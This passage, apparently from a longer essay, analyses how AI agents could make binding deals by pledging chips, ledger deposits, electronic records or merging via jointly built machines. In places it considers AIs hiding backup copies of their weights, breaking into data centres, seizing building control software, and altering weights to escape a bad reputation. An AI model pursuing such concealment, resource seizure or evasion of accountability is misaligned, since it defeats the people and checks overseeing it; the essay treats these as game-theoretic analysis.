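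These figures assume that A can't replace the chips for less. Chips can be replaced, as weights can, but buying another chip usually costs far more than copying a file. A would also have to wait for delivery and find somewhere with enough electricity to run it.

Deciding when to return the pledge is also easier here. A promises to leave the cluster, so the holder can return the chips once B controls the cluster. An open-ended promise, such as never to attack B, would have the same problem as the American one.

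A can use its chips remotely during the six months, so an honest A gives up much less than it would by handing over its only copy of a model. Hidden copies of A's weights are also less useful, because A can't run them on chips it has lost.

But the holder might want the chips for itself and falsely claim a breach to get them. Harack and colleagues suggest that parties sharing a neutral data centre might each reserve the right to destroy any device there that can store data. They suggest this to protect secrets, but it would also help here. If A could destroy its own chips remotely, a dishonest holder would gain little by seizing them, though A would still lose them.

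Recovery by force would probably look different as well. A may have no army and can't remove a chip remotely, but it might use its network connection to the building to take over the software that controls the doors, the power supply and the shutdown command. The holder would need a way to cut the power by hand.

The chips could instead stay in A's building and run only while B keeps issuing a digital licence. Harack and colleagues think such a lock could give parties more to lose by leaving an agreement. A lock on a whole rack might be easy to get around by rearranging the hardware, while one inside the chip could be extremely difficult to defeat, depending on its design. Several parties could also share the power to issue licences. If all of them had to agree, each would have a veto, and an attacker could stop A's chips by destroying one party's key.

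B also has to ask who owns the chips. If A's developer owns them, A loses only the use of them, and the developer might buy replacements. The developer may also not want A to pledge them at all.

Historical artefacts would probably make poor pledges for AIs. A nation may treasure a crown because of its history, which a perfect replica doesn't share. Unless an AI also cared about that history, it would value the crown only for its sale price.

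### Money that A can spend only once

Digital money is data, so A could try to promise the same deposit to two holders. A shared ledger, such as Bitcoin's, prevents this:

1. Thousands of computers keep copies of a list showing how much money each account controls.
2. To pay 40 units to the holder, A signs a message with its private key. The computers check the signature and whether A's account still contains the money.
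3. The computers agree on the order of all payments. If A also signs a message sending the same 40 units to another of its own accounts, only the payment that comes first counts.

Copying the list or its key does not make A richer. The 40 units are unique because everyone who accepts the money uses the same list.

For the cluster deal, A could put 40 units in an account that opens only with signatures from any two of A, B and a neutral agent. If A leaves on time, A and the agent return the money to A. If A overstays, B and the agent can send it to an address for which nobody has a key, which effectively destroys it. The deposit works like the son in Friedman's rice deal. B can also see on the ledger that the money has gone, whereas it would have to take the agent's word that a file had been deleted.

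B and the agent could send the 40 units to B instead, which would exactly cover B's loss from lending the cluster. But B would then gain from a false accusation, and the agent couldn't use the ledger to judge the accusation, because the ledger doesn't record who is using the cluster.

A deposit easily passes the first two tests. Whether the loss is large enough depends on A's finances. A deposit of 40 holds A to its promise only if A has 40 units and cares about losing them, which it may not if the money belongs to its developer. If A became much richer during the six months, it might stop caring about the deposit. Weights looked attractive as a pledge partly because an AI without money may still have weights.

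Pledging the key to an account is no better than pledging a file, because A can keep a copy of the key. The holder therefore has to move the money to an account whose key A has never seen. Similarly, A could pledge control of a website or a factory by letting the holder change the passwords, which would make A's old ones useless.

A ledger could record that one copy of a model was in escrow, but every other copy would still run, because running the weights doesn't depend on the ledger.

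### Making one record count as the original

Trade lawyers have dealt with a similar problem. A bill of lading is a document that entitles whoever possesses it to collect goods from a ship. A paper bill has one original to hand over, but an electronic one can have any number of identical copies, so several people might claim the same cargo.

In 2017 the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law for electronic transferable records (UNCITRAL, 2017). It replaces possession of a paper document with exclusive control of the electronic record. The system used to establish control can be a central registry, a token or a ledger shared by many computers.

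The drafters initially wanted the record to be unique, but they gave that up. UNCITRAL's explanatory note accepts that an absolute guarantee against copying may not be technically feasible, and adds that paper doesn't provide one either. The purpose was to stop several people from claiming the same goods or payment, and for that it's enough to identify which record counts and who controls it.

The UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* takes a similar approach, requiring a reliable system that distinguishes the document from any copies and lets only one person, or one group acting jointly, control it at a time. Anyone who transfers the document must lose control of it. The UK Government's *Legal background* to the Act explains that only one controller is allowed in order to prevent "double spending", which ledgers also prevent for money.

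The Act treats an electronic trade document as a physical thing for the purposes of Scottish legislation on pledges, so a Scottish merchant could pledge an electronic bill of lading to a bank. An extra copy would not weaken the bank's security, because the shipping company would hand over the cargo only to whoever controlled the recognised document.

None of this would help with weights. Under the Act, merely reading or viewing a document doesn't count as using it, because a reader can't collect the cargo. But anyone who can read a weights file can copy it, and an unrecognised copy works as well as the recognised one. To change that, nearly every suitable chip would have to block unregistered models.

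The law would be more useful for pledging hardware. Its examples of trade documents include warehouse receipts, which entitle the holder to collect stored goods, and UNCITRAL hopes electronic receipts will help farmers borrow. A could likewise pledge the receipt for a warehouse full of chips, although it couldn't use the chips while they were stored.

### Handing everything to a jointly built machine

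Two AIs could also go much further than pledging some of their assets, and merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Or they can merge, but then the managers and staff may pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

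Dai thinks two AIs could merge without that drawback. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would check the new AI as it was built, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

In 2009 Dai worked out a version called secure joint construction, based on an idea of Tim Freeman's. Freeman had wanted a way for one AI to prove to another what program it runs. The AI would agree to let a new machine replace it, and both AIs would watch the construction to make sure that the machine ran the promised program. The old AI would then shut down and give the machine all its resources. Dai's change was to have both AIs do this:

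1. A and B agree on a program for the new machine.
2. They watch the machine being built and check that it runs that program.
3. Each transfers its assets to the machine and shuts down.

Whoever transfers its assets first seems to take a risk, since the other might then keep its own. To remove the risk, A and B program the machine to carry out the joint plan only if both transfer. If only one does, the machine uses that party's assets exactly as that party would have.

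Suppose the joint plan is to spend six months on A's projects and the next six on B's. If A transfers its assets and B doesn't, A's assets still serve A's goals, and A gets 0, the same as without a deal. If both transfer, A gets 20 and B gets 10. Neither gains by withholding its assets. The switch after six months doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because A, which would have been tempted to keep using the cluster, no longer controls it.

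In theory, the method can enforce any deal that gives each side at least as much as it could guarantee itself on its own. Dai conjectured that it would allow the same agreements that AIs could reach by reading each other's source code, as the programs do in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments. A and B would still have to bargain over how to weight their goals.

The machine would be harder to check than this suggests if it were a large neural network. A and B could confirm which weights went into it by watching the construction, but they could not confirm what it would do with the assets. It might have goals that neither of them wanted.

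For the cluster, a simple controller might be enough, and a full merger seems excessive for a deal worth 20 to A. A and B could jointly build a controller that gives A access for six months and then gives access to B. Its program would be short enough for them to check line by line. The controller wouldn't stop A from tampering with the hardware, though, and many promises are too complicated for such a device to enforce.

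Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one. Minds that couldn't merge but could change themselves might all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. Dai suggested that this process could stop when only two groups were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party. The two groups would also have nobody to hold their hostages.

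### Does it matter if an old copy survives?

If A hides a backup of its weights before it shuts down, the backup would cancel most of the penalty in a weights pledge. After a merger, however, the backup controls nothing, because copying A does not copy what it owned. The new machine still controls A's cluster, money and accounts, so B has little to fear from the backup as long as it stays on a disk.

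A backup that can regain resources is more dangerous. An ally could start it on a rented server, and it would remember A's old passwords and the weak points in A's data centre. The new machine should change every password and key as soon as it takes over. The backup might still break in or persuade somebody to help it.

Suppose the backup has a chance q of retaking the cluster, which would be worth 50 to A. If a failed attempt carries no penalty, the backup can try at almost any odds, because the new machine will keep pursuing A's goals and A will still get its 20. B could insist on a rule that the machine abandons A's goals if a copy of A attacks it. A would then expect 50q from an attack and 20 from leaving the machine alone, so attacking is worthwhile only if q is above 40%. The rule puts an honest A at risk, because somebody else could steal a copy of its weights and use it to attack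 the machine.

The backup could also leave the machine alone and build up new resources elsewhere. B might not mind if it did so honestly. But if A could get from a rented server to a large cluster within a few months, it wouldn't have lost much by handing over its assets. The same is true of pledged chips and money, so all these pledges work best against an AI that can't easily replace what it gives up. To regain its position, an AI would have to acquire and keep hardware and money, not just start a copy of itself on another machine.

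### A reputation and a new name

A's reputation is what others believe about its past conduct, so A can't duplicate it by copying its weights. If a thousand copies of A run under one name, they share one reputation, and a single copy that cheats can damage it for all of them. Nobody has to hold the pledge, because B can publicise a breach, although B could also make a false accusation.

However, A can easily abandon a reputation. It can cheat under one name, alter its weights slightly so that their fingerprint no longer matches, and return under another name.

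Suppose A expects ten more deals worth 20 each if it keeps its good reputation. If it can cheat and start again as a newcomer, it loses only the deals it misses before others trust it, not the full 200. If newcomers miss one deal, A loses 20, which is less than it would gain by cheating. If they miss three, A loses 60, which is enough to give it a reason to stay honest. Reputation is therefore a stronger pledge when others treat AIs with no history worse, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

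A name is harder for A to abandon if it is tied to something A can't easily replace, such as a deposit, a known data centre or a developer that vouches for it. Even then, the name works as a pledge only if A needs other people's trust. Patell and Guest warn that a state with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation, because other countries could do little to punish it. Similarly, an AI that no longer needed trading partners would have little reason to protect its reputation.
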